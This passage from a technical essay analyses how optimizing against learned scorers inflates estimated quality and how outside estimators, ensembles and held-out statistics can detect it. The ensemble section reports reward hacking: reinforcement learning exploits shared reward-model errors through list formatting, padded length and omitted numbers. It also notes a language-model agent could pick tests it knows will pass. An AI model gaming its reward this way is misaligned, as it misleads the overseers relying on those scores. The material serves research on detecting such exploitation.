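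visible gap = (1 − ρ) × 11.6

hidden inflation = ρ × 11.6

At a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about 5.8 nats and another 5.8 stay hidden. At 0.9, the gap is only 1.2 nats.

Developers seldom know this correlation, and they cannot work it out from the gaps between estimators. If each estimator's errors have standard deviation σ, the gaps between two estimators' scores on ordinary theories have standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A value of 3 nats fits both σ = 3 with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 6.7 with ρ = 0.9. In the second case, the winner's expected inflation is about 26 nats, and rescoring reveals less than 3 nats of it. To tell the two cases apart, developers need some true likelihoods, for example from exact calculation on small problems.

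The choice of what to vary affects how much of the error is shared.

| What differs between the estimators | Mistakes that rescoring can reveal | Mistakes they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of the starting weights and the order of the data | Anything due to the data or the design |
| Training data | Accidents of one sample | Faults in the source of both samples, or in the design |
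| Architecture | Blind spots of one design | Faults in the data |
| Pretraining run | Associations that one run happened to learn | Associations that similar text teaches every run |

### Setting the threshold

Two sound estimators never agree exactly, so the developer needs to know how large a gap is normal. The developer can measure this on reference theories that the generator proposed before any scoring, with about the same length and subject as the finalists. If there are 999 of them and the threshold is their tenth-largest gap, the gap for another unselected theory of the same kind has a 1% chance of exceeding it. A constant difference between the estimators doesn't affect the test. If B scores every theory 4 nats lower than A does, every gap rises by 4 nats, and so does the threshold.

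In the 10,000-theory example with a correlation of 0.5 and one other estimator, this threshold is about 7 nats. The winner's gap averages 5.8 nats with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the test detects it only about a third of the time. Averaging five other estimators lowers the threshold to 5.4 nats and raises the detection rate to 58%. Even an unlimited number of estimators would raise the rate only to about 70%.

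The new scores are useful even when no theory is flagged. In the same example, a theory that was truly 8 nats better than the rest, and that A scored without error, typically ranked behind about 38 overrated ones. If B also scores it without error, only about three of those 38 still outrank it on B's scores, and only about one does when the scores of five other estimators are averaged. But a theory chosen for its high score from B is likely to be one that B overrates, so the developer needs another estimator to score it fairly.

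### An experiment with molecules

The experiment closest to this procedure comes from drug design, where programs generate molecules and a learned model predicts whether each will act on a given protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, set out to show failures that the usual performance measures miss. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the experiment in detail and repeat it.

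Renz's team used public data on three proteins, known as EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. The datasets contained 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40, 140 and 59 were active. The researchers divided each dataset at random into halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote:

- The optimization model learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
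- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

A molecule's score was the share of trees that voted "active". Three search methods then looked for molecules with high optimization scores. One mutated and recombined molecules, another generated them as text with a neural network, and the third searched a neural network's learned representation of chemical space. Each method ran ten times per protein.

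The optimization score rose in every case, and both control scores lagged behind it. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the data control sometimes stopped rising or fell, and it lagged further behind than the model control did. Changing the data therefore exposed more error than changing only the seed. The generated molecules also came to resemble the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of one model and one sample, and suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

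### What the reply explained

Langevin and colleagues pointed out that this conclusion assumes the three models agree about ordinary molecules with high scores, which nobody had checked. They held out 10% of each dataset before splitting the rest into the two halves, then enlarged the held-out group tenfold by adding variants of its molecules. The variants needed no laboratory results because they were used only to compare the models' scores. A developer could also enlarge a reference group of theories by adding variants, for instance with different constants.

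The models disagreed before any search began. Among the held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores, the optimization and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On EGFR, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimization model scored below 0.2 on the data control.

Langevin and colleagues then estimated how large a gap such disagreement would produce by itself. They divided the range of optimization scores into 25 bins. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores from held-out molecules in the same bin and used these to build an interval that should contain 95% of control scores. The control scores during the searches never fell below this interval. The disagreement already present could therefore explain the entire original gap, though they add that this does not rule out exploitation by the searches.

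They also built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start. For the first, they paired similar molecules from a fourth dataset and split each pair between the two halves. For the second, they kept the JAK2 data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules at the end of every branch, so that single examples had less influence. The large gap disappeared on both tasks. However, they also started the searches from the held-out molecules, whereas the original study started from a random set drawn from a much larger database, so the new starting point may explain part of the improvement.

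Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, summarize the reply as blaming the data split. The reply places more emphasis on small, noisy datasets, because equally accurate models trained on them can score different molecules highly.

For a theory generator, this defense shows that the search is not at fault, but it does not make the score trustworthy. In the 10,000-theory example, the search only picks the top score, and an unselected theory with the same score from A would also have an expected gap of 5.8 nats. The winner would therefore pass a threshold matched for score, like the intervals in the reply, even though its estimated likelihood is 11.6 nats too high. Such a threshold is useful for detecting a generator that has found worse errors than ordinary selection would. To find out whether the winner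 is overrated, a developer should compare it with unselected theories of every score.

The gap can also disappear without the molecules improving. On the tasks where the models agreed, some of the generated molecules looked useless to a chemist, with long chains of sulfur atoms or the same ring repeated many times. The predictions of activity may still have been right, since an active molecule can make a bad drug. But agreement among the three models could not have revealed the problem. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a review from 2025, still lists the exploitation of scoring functions among the field's challenges.

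### Why a second predictor can be a poor judge

Kajino and colleagues analyzed the dispute mathematically. They compare three values for a set of generated molecules: the score from the predictor that guided the search, the score from the same type of predictor trained on unlimited data, and the true value. The total bias is then

(score − unlimited-data score) + (unlimited-data score − true value)

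They call the first bracket the reuse-and-finiteness bias, since it comes from a limited sample and from using that sample twice. It is close to individual error. The second bracket, the misspecification bias, is close to shared error, because every predictor of the same type would have it. This bias tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the data.

They measured both biases by treating an existing predictor as the truth, much as Gao's team used a gold reward model. With 128 training molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice as large as the other. A second predictor of the same type would then have revealed only about a third of the inflation, even with unlimited data.

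A second predictor trained on a limited set of held-out records also makes errors that may not average to zero. Ordinary validation only averages the held-out records, so their noise cancels out over many repetitions. Kajino and colleagues prove that with N records, the second predictor's errors can make the error in the estimate of the reuse-and-finiteness bias shrink only as fast as 1/N, the same rate as the bias itself. The developer may then be unable to distinguish the bias from the error in its estimate.

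They recommend the bootstrap instead. The developer draws N records at random from the original N, allowing repeats, then trains a new predictor and runs a new search on this sample. The new predictor and the original one both score the molecules that the search finds, and the average difference over many samples estimates the bias. The remaining error shrinks as 1/N². In an experiment with 1,000 molecules, the bootstrap underestimated the bias, but the correction still improved the performance estimate.

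The bootstrap required 20 extra searches, which may be more than a theory generator can run, and it does not reduce the misspecification bias. Kajino and colleagues reduced that bias by keeping the generator close to known molecules, but it then found worse molecules. For an estimator trained on simulations, running more simulations would be an easy way to reduce the finite-sample part of the bias, but it would not help a network whose design cannot represent a certain kind of theory.

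### Ensembles of reward models

Research on language models has mostly used disagreement in another way, by building it into the score that the search optimizes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They tried three ways to combine the scores:

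- the mean of the five
- the minimum of the five
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five

A separate gold model with 7 billion parameters served as the ground truth. Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of the preference labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human judges.

They tested best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, about 8.4 nats of divergence from the original language model. The gold score did not decline when they optimized the minimum or the penalized mean, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still pull up an average. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced the decline, but eliminated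 it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from human judges. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each network read. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data.

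Differences between reward models appeared once a search had selected responses. When the other models scored the response that one reward model had scored highest, those from the same pretraining run as that model rated it much higher than those from other runs did, and larger models did not close this gap. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed thus shared a substantial part of their error. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

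Ensembles showed the same pattern. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models were better than the original language model's in 85.3% of cases, as judged by an even larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds.

But even the models from different pretraining runs shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. When the target was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length. Those optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so comparing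 their scores did not reveal the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The choice of judge also affected the results. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the others. When the researchers used a general language model that had not been trained on that data, they found more cases in which further training had made the responses worse. An outside estimator that shares its training data with the optimized one can therefore miss a decline that a judge without that shared data would detect.

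Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate output layers and got about the same gold scores as with three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to save compute, including training only a small set of added weights for an ensemble and averaging several models' parameters into one model. These methods may work well inside a search, but they look less promising as outside judges because output layers on the same network would share most of its blind spots.

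### Inside and outside the search

An outside estimator is useful because the search has not used its scores. Once the reward includes those scores, the generator favors theories that all the estimators overrate, so disagreement among them becomes a weaker sign that a theory is overrated.

In the 10,000-theory example with a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimators reduces the standard deviation of the error from 3 to 2.3 nats. Averaging divides the variance of the individual parts of the error by five but does not change the variance of the shared part.

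| What the search maximizes | Winner's expected inflation (nats) | Part that an outside estimator reveals | Part that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimator's score | 11.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Mean of five estimators' scores | 9.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The ensemble makes the winner more accurate overall, but most of the remaining error is shared and the gap nearly vanishes. A small gap is therefore less reassuring after optimizing an ensemble than after optimizing one estimator.

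Taking the minimum similarly fails when all the estimators share an error that makes them overrate the theory. The estimators also need a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the minimum meaningless. They therefore added a term to the training objective that kept the scores near zero. Some ratio estimators have a similar arbitrary error for each dataset, which a developer would have to remove before taking the minimum.

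A developer can combine the two uses by optimizing the generator against several estimators and holding out at least one other. The held-out estimator's scores must stay out of the optimization, because a generator that repeatedly receives them can learn to fit them too.

### How strongly separate models agree when they are wrong

Recent studies suggest that language models make correlated errors even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing weak outside estimators with better ones could make the estimators' errors less independent.

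Correlations among probability forecasts are more relevant to likelihood estimators. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training barely changed the average. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the estimators in the 10,000-theory example had errors this strongly correlated, rescoring would reveal 2.7 of the 11.6 nats and miss the other 8.9. The true correlation could be lower than 0.77, because forecasts can be compared only with what happened. If two perfect forecasters both give 70% to an event that then fails to occur, they have identical errors, though neither made a mistake.

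A majority vote among estimators doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. So if 14 estimators rate a theory highly and one rates it poorly, the low score may deserve a closer look.

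These language models learned from huge and probably overlapping collections of text, whereas small likelihood estimators can learn from separate simulations, so their errors may be less alike. LawZero's Predictor is closer to the language models in this respect, because several Predictors trained on the same contextualized dataset would all learn any mistakes in it. Training even one more Predictor at full scale would also be expensive.

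### New theories that only one estimator understands

A large gap can also mean that the other estimators are wrong. Suppose rain depends on the sea temperature three months earlier under some theory, and the true log-likelihood of 100 days of weather under that theory is −50 nats. Estimator A was trained on simulations with such delays and returns −50. The others were not, so they use a 50% chance of rain each day and return −69. The gap would also be 19 nats if the true value were −69 and A had overestimated it.

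This is likely to happen with the sequential method of Papamakarios and colleagues, which runs extra simulations in the region the search is moving toward. Estimator A is trained on those simulations, but an outside estimator trained only on the first round is not. The developer can train the outside estimators on their own simulations from the same region, with different random draws. They then have as much information about the new theory as A does, but their training data doesn't share the chance patterns in A's. This works only if a program can simulate the theory.

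The reference group can also cause false alarms. Suppose the two estimators' errors have a standard deviation of 3 nats on familiar theories and 6 on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.5 in both cases. A threshold of 7 nats wrongly flags 1% of unselected familiar theories but 12% of unfamiliar ones. A separate threshold of 14 nats for unfamiliar theories brings their rate down to 1%, but a theory that A overrates by 10 nats could then easily pass.

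If the developer discards every flagged theory, the system will become biased toward ideas that all its estimators can already score accurately, which defeats much of the purpose of generating theories. A flagged theory should instead go to a scorer that uses no estimator. For the sea-temperature theory, this scorer could calculate the theory's forecasts directly and add up their log scores over the 100 days, which would show whether −50 or −69 is correct.

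## How much held-out evidence is needed

An independent scorer keeps the estimator's mistakes out of a comparison, but with too few held-out records a theory can still win or lose by luck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that such systems commonly produce studies too small to answer their own questions. The number of records a developer needs depends on whether the aim is to choose between two theories, measure how well a theory predicts, or rule out rare failures. We first assume that the scorer is exact and that all the theories were written before anyone consulted the held-out records.

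### Choosing between two theories

If one of two theories is true, its log score pulls ahead of the other's by an average of D nats per record, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe this as the rate at which evidence would grow for someone who knew the true distribution. An average lead of a factor of F therefore takes

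n = ln F / D

records. At 0.01 nats per record, a factor of 1,000 takes 6.9/0.01, or about 690 records. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time provides roughly this much evidence per flip against the theory that it is fair.

That is only an average. After 690 flips of the 57% coin, the true theory's lead has a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats, so the theory falls short of a factor of 1,000 about half the time and is behind about 3% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of reaching the factor of 1,000 needs about 1,650 flips.

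The developer also has to decide whether to add the held-out scores to the scores from the search or replace them. In the example of 10,000 equally good theories, the winner's search score was 11.6 nats too high on average. Suppose a rival is truly better by 0.01 nats per record. If the developer adds the scores together, it takes 1,160 extra records to cancel the inflation, or 1,850 records in all. Replacing the search scores avoids the need for those extra records but discards any real evidence the old scores contained.

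The prior still applies after the replacement. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts 6.9 nats behind, so at this rate it takes about 690 records to make up the difference.

### Measuring many theories at once

A likelihood ratio shows which theory is ahead but not how well either one predicts. For that, the developer needs the average score to be close to its long-run value. Hoeffding's inequality says how likely a large miss is. If n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, then

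P(|average − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For K theories, the chance that at least one average misses by ε is no more than the sum of the individual chances, which is 2K exp(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so the formula applies to it. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, one theory needs about 4,600 records and a million theories need about 21,900. The number of theories has little effect because the formula takes its logarithm, but halving ε quadruples the records needed. With 21,900 records, the developer can pick the best of the million theories and have 95% confidence that its measured score is within 0.02 of the truth. This holds only if the developer fixed the list beforehand, because a generator that learns from the results can write theories that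 were never on it.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, so it often overstates the number of records needed. For the 57% coin, the true theory and the fair-coin theory differ by only 0.0049 in average Brier score. According to the inequality, measuring each average accurately enough to separate them requires about 365,000 flips. But on any one flip, the difference between the two scores is either −0.065 or +0.075, a range of only 0.14. Applying the inequality to this difference reduces the requirement to about 1,500 flips. This is another reason to compare theories by the difference in their scores on each record.

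### Why log scores need a limit

The log score has no lower limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to an event that happens once in 1,000 records. The theory scores −230 nats each time the event occurs, which lowers its average score by 0.23 nats per record. A sample of 500 records has a 61% chance of containing no such event, in which case the theory looks 0.23 nats per record better than it is. If the theory gives the event a probability of zero, its true average is minus infinity, but a sample without the event would not show this.

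*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) deals with the problem by prediction smoothing, which mixes each forecast with a uniform distribution. For a yes-or-no event and a mixing weight of α, the smoothed forecast is

(1 − α) × forecast + α/2

With α = 0.02, every forecast lies between 1% and 99%, and the log score can vary by at most ln 99, or 4.6 nats. The required number of records is proportional to the square of this range, so measuring one theory's average score to within 0.02 nats takes about 97,000 records, compared with 4,600 for the same accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

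Stronger smoothing reduces the number of records needed. With α = 0.2, forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, and about 22,000 records are enough. But the bound applies to the smoothed forecasts, and stronger smoothing increases the log loss of a theory whose forecasts are close to certain and correct. When an event forecast at 99.9% happens, the log loss is about 0.001 nats without smoothing, about 0.01 nats with α = 0.02, and 0.11 nats with α = 0.2.

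### Bounds based on a theory's length

The union bound needs a finite list, but a generator can write theories of any length. A prefix code gets around this. It assigns each theory a string of bits in such a way that no string is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the values of 2^(−L), where L is the length of each string, add up to at most 1. The developer can then allow each theory a risk of δ × 2^(−L) instead of δ/K. The risks still add up to at most δ, however many theories there are, and the requirement becomes

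n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a 200-bit theory requires about 178,000 records, and each further bit adds about 870. The table compares these requirements with those for lists fixed in advance, also assuming scores between 0 and 1 and a 5% risk.

| Theories covered | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 740 | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 10,000, fixed in advance | 2,600 | 16,100 | 64,500 |
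| 1,000,000, fixed in advance | 3,500 | 21,900 | 87,500 |
| Any theory of 200 bits | 28,500 | 178,000 | 712,000 |
| Any theory of 1,000 bits | 139,000 | 871,000 | 3,480,000 |

The last two rows hold however the theory was chosen, even if the generator had read every held-out record, because the bound covers all theories in the code at once. A developer who keeps the records sealed and tests a single finished theory needs only 4,600 records, which for a 200-bit theory is over 170,000 fewer than the bound requires.

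*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses a bound of the same form for language models, with the compressed model's size as the length. The bound adds 2 ln C nats for a model compressed to C bits, because an ordinary compressed file is not by itself a prefix code. For a 200-bit theory, this adds 10.6 nats, which requires about 13,000 more records.

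The developer must finalize the code before drawing the held-out records. Otherwise someone could define a code in which a single bit stands for all of those records.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Counting every parameter of a large neural network would make such a bound useless. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, propose a shorter count. They imagine a referee who knew everything humanity knew when the test set was created, then fell asleep, and has just woken up. A model's length is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce its result. This count leaves out most of a network's parameters, because the referee can retrain the network from new random values.

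The description has to spell out anything discovered since the test set was created, because researchers may have adopted it for its good test results. Arora and Zhang use the 2012 version of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Training "with momentum 0.9" takes few bits to describe because the referee already knows the technique. Batch normalization came later, so the description has to include its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

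Arora and Zhang applied this to two well-known networks, using the 50,000 images on which researchers had compared models. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on those images. If the referee already knew AlexNet, an earlier network that may have been developed without using the 2012 images, describing ResNet-152 took 426 bits and the upper bound on its true error was 7.39%. Otherwise, the description took 729 bits and the bound was 8.49%. With the 426-bit description, Hoeffding's inequality would give about 10%. Arora and Zhang's bound is tighter because it takes into account that an error rate near 5% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%.

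The bit count depends partly on judgment. Arora and Zhang count English at one bit per character, or at ten bits per word, assuming that a vocabulary of 875 words would be enough for a training recipe. Counting by word raises ResNet's longer description from 729 to 1,032 bits and its bound to 9.49%.

At ten bits per word, a theory of 100 English words takes 1,000 bits, and the table shows how much held-out evidence that requires. If the theory came from a generator that was frozen before the test, it can instead be identified by its position in the generator's output. "Sample number 700,000" takes only about 20 bits, which is another form of the union bound over a million theories. This shortcut fails once the generator has been retrained on the test results, because the description must not depend on those results.

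A language model that translates theories into forecasts is also part of the evaluation. If it has been exposed to the held-out records, a theory only a few words long could prompt it to reproduce them, and the theory's brevity would no longer guarantee anything.

### Records that are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent scores. When scores resemble their neighbors, n records contain less information than their number suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent scores whose average would vary equally:

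n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρₖ is the correlation between scores k records apart. In the earlier example of persistent weather, with a 20% chance of a switch each day, wetness on adjacent days has a correlation of 0.6, on days two apart 0.36, and so on. These correlations add up to 1.5, so the effective sample size is n/4. A theory that forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day has a score that depends only on whether the day is wet, so it would need about 18,400 days, or 50 years, to match 4,600 independent records. This is a rough guide and not a guarantee, since the effective sample size describes only the variance of the average.

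How much each day counts as evidence depends on whether the daily scores are correlated, not on whether the weather is. If a theory correctly forecasts a 20% chance of a switch each day, its score for each day depends on whether the weather switched. Switches are independent from day to day, so the scores are too, and all 4,600 days count in full.

Likelihood ratios can account for dependence between records directly. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the records need not be independent if each factor in the ratio is conditional on the earlier records. For example, two theories that both forecast tomorrow's weather from the weather so far can be compared without any correction for dependence.

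For records that come in groups, such as several reports of one storm, the formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of records in each group and r the correlation between scores within a group. If 6,000 reports describe 1,000 storms, six to a storm, and r is 0.9, the effective sample size is about 1,090. Averaging the scores for each storm and counting storms gives nearly the same answer and does not require anyone to estimate r.

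### Rare failures

A theory can have a good average score and still occasionally fail badly. Suppose a failure is a record to which the theory gave a probability below 0.1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent records is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if there are no failures in n records, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand records without a failure therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

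A developer needs 30,000 clean records to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, and three million to support a claim of less than one in a million, the rate used earlier for an overconfident Predictor. The records also have to resemble the queries the system will receive.

Passing every test is weaker evidence for a theory if the developer chose the theory because it passed. If a million theories were tested on the same n records, the upper bound on the failure rate of any theory with no failures is ln(1,000,000/0.05)/n, or about 17/n. A thousand records without a failure then rule out only failure rates above 1.7%.

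Failures that occur only under unusual conditions take longer to rule out. If severe storms come on one day in 200, a developer needs about 30 storms without a failure, or about 6,000 days of data, to show that a theory fails on fewer than 10% of them.

### E-values and stopping early

All these formulas fix the number of records in advance, but a developer will want to stop once the answer is clear and continue if it is not. This is a mistake with ordinary significance tests, because someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

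E-values permit stopping a test at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis, the claim under test, is true. It can be understood as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that are fair if the null is true, so a large payoff is evidence against the null.

The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the null is that a coin is fair and the rival theory is that it lands heads 57% of the time. Each head multiplies the gambler's money by 0.57/0.5 = 1.14, and each tail multiplies it by 0.43/0.5 = 0.86. If the coin is fair, these factors average 1. If the rival theory is right, the money grows by about 0.01 nats per flip, the highest average rate any way of betting can achieve.

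Ville's inequality, from 1939, puts the chance that the money ever reaches c times the original stake at no more than 1/c if the null is true. A developer can therefore check after every flip and reject the fair-coin theory when the money reaches 20 times the stake, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reaching that threshold takes about 300 flips on average if the rival theory is right. The same inequality applies to the factor of 1,000 that took 690 records. If the null were true, the chance of reaching that factor would be at most 1 in 1,000, no matter when the developer chose to stop.

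An ordinary 5% test can also be written as an e-value that equals 20 if the result is significant and 0 otherwise. *Safe Testing* (2019) calls this kind valid but useless. E-values from successive tests are multiplied together, so one insignificant result makes the product zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The paper proposes judging e-values by their expected growth instead of by the chance of a single significant result. Theories that give possible events a probability of zero create the same danger, which is another reason for smoothing.

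A baseline theory often has adjustable parameters, and then the null is a whole family of theories. *Universal Inference* (2019) gives a test that works for any such family with a likelihood:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a rival theory by any method.
3. Divide the rival's likelihood on the second part by the highest likelihood that any member of the baseline family gives to that part.
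4. Reject the baseline if the ratio is at least 1/α, where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm.

The baseline is fitted to the second part of the data and the rival is not, so an overfitted rival usually fails to beat it. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), the method is typically less efficient than the standard likelihood ratio test by a factor of about 2 to 4 in simple problems where that test works. Bayes factors instead average the baseline's likelihood over a prior. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, reports that they are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses, though they are often said to be immune in general.

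A learned likelihood can break the guarantee. Suppose a theory makes the same forecasts as the null, but a network overstates the theory's log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per flip. The estimated ratio then reaches 20 after 300 flips, and the developer rejects a true null. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly warns that code lengths can look like e-values without being valid ones. If the network's probabilities for heads and tails sum to one and are fixed before each flip, the bet is fair whatever other mistakes the network makes. Winning then shows that the network forecasts better than the null, though the theory may have contributed nothing.

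The gambler can also spread the stake over many theories, for example by placing a share of 2^(−L) on each theory of L bits. The total winnings are at least as large as those from any one share. To reject the null at the 5% level, a 200-bit theory must therefore beat the null by a factor of 20 × 2²⁰⁰, or 141.6 nats. At 0.01 nats per record this takes about 14,200 records, far fewer than the 178,000 in the table. The test is again valid however the theory was found, but it shows only that the null is wrong, whereas 178,000 records are enough to measure the theory's own score to within 0.02.

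When neither theory is exactly true, a developer may only want to know which has predicted better so far. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives an interval for the average difference in their scores that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method requires no unverifiable assumptions about how the outcomes arise, and Choe and Ramdas tried it on baseball and weather forecasts.

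### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values to test hypotheses written in ordinary language. Their system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. For a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", the null is that it does not. POPPER then repeats four steps:

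1. One language-model agent proposes a measurable consequence of the null, such as no correlation between ZAP70 and related genes across tissues. It sees the names of the available data tables and columns but none of the values.
2. A second language model rates how strongly the null implies this consequence and rejects weak proposals.
3. Another agent writes and runs code to test the consequence, and returns a p-value.
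4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.

It declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 1/α, and gives up after a fixed number of tests. The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0.5, which matches the paper's worked example, a p-value of 1 halves the total and a p-value of 0.0088 multiplies it by 5.3. With α = 0.1 the total has to reach 10, which a single test can achieve only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less. A likelihood ratio would usually gain more from the same data, but it requires theories with explicit probabilities.

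Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroyed any real relationships. Each cell of the table gives the share of false hypotheses that POPPER validated, which should be at most 10%, followed by its power, the share of true hypotheses it validated.

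| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| Likelihood ratios estimated by a language model | 15.2% / 42.8% | 1.6% / 18.5% | 18.0% / 35.7% |

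The paper reports that POPPER's error rate stayed below 10% on every dataset, though one measured rate was 10.3%. That excess is well within chance, because with 86 false hypotheses and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would typically vary by about 3 percentage points. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, nine biostatisticians and computational biologists had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast.

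The method in the last row is the closest to a learned likelihood estimator. Its error rate was too high on two datasets, and on the third it was so conservative that it missed more than 80% of the true hypotheses. The rest of the procedure was the same, so replacing a fixed conversion with a language model's estimate was enough to make the procedure lose control of its error rate.

POPPER's guarantee depends on its agents, because the proof assumes that each tested consequence follows from the null and that each p-value is valid. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the system validated 23% of the false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2. Even in the standard version, the relevance checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied, compared with 77% for human raters.

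The proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. This is doubtful for public gene databases, since a language model's training data may include papers that report their contents, and the model could use those reports to choose tests that will succeed. The experiment could not have detected this, because nobody had published results for the shuffled columns.

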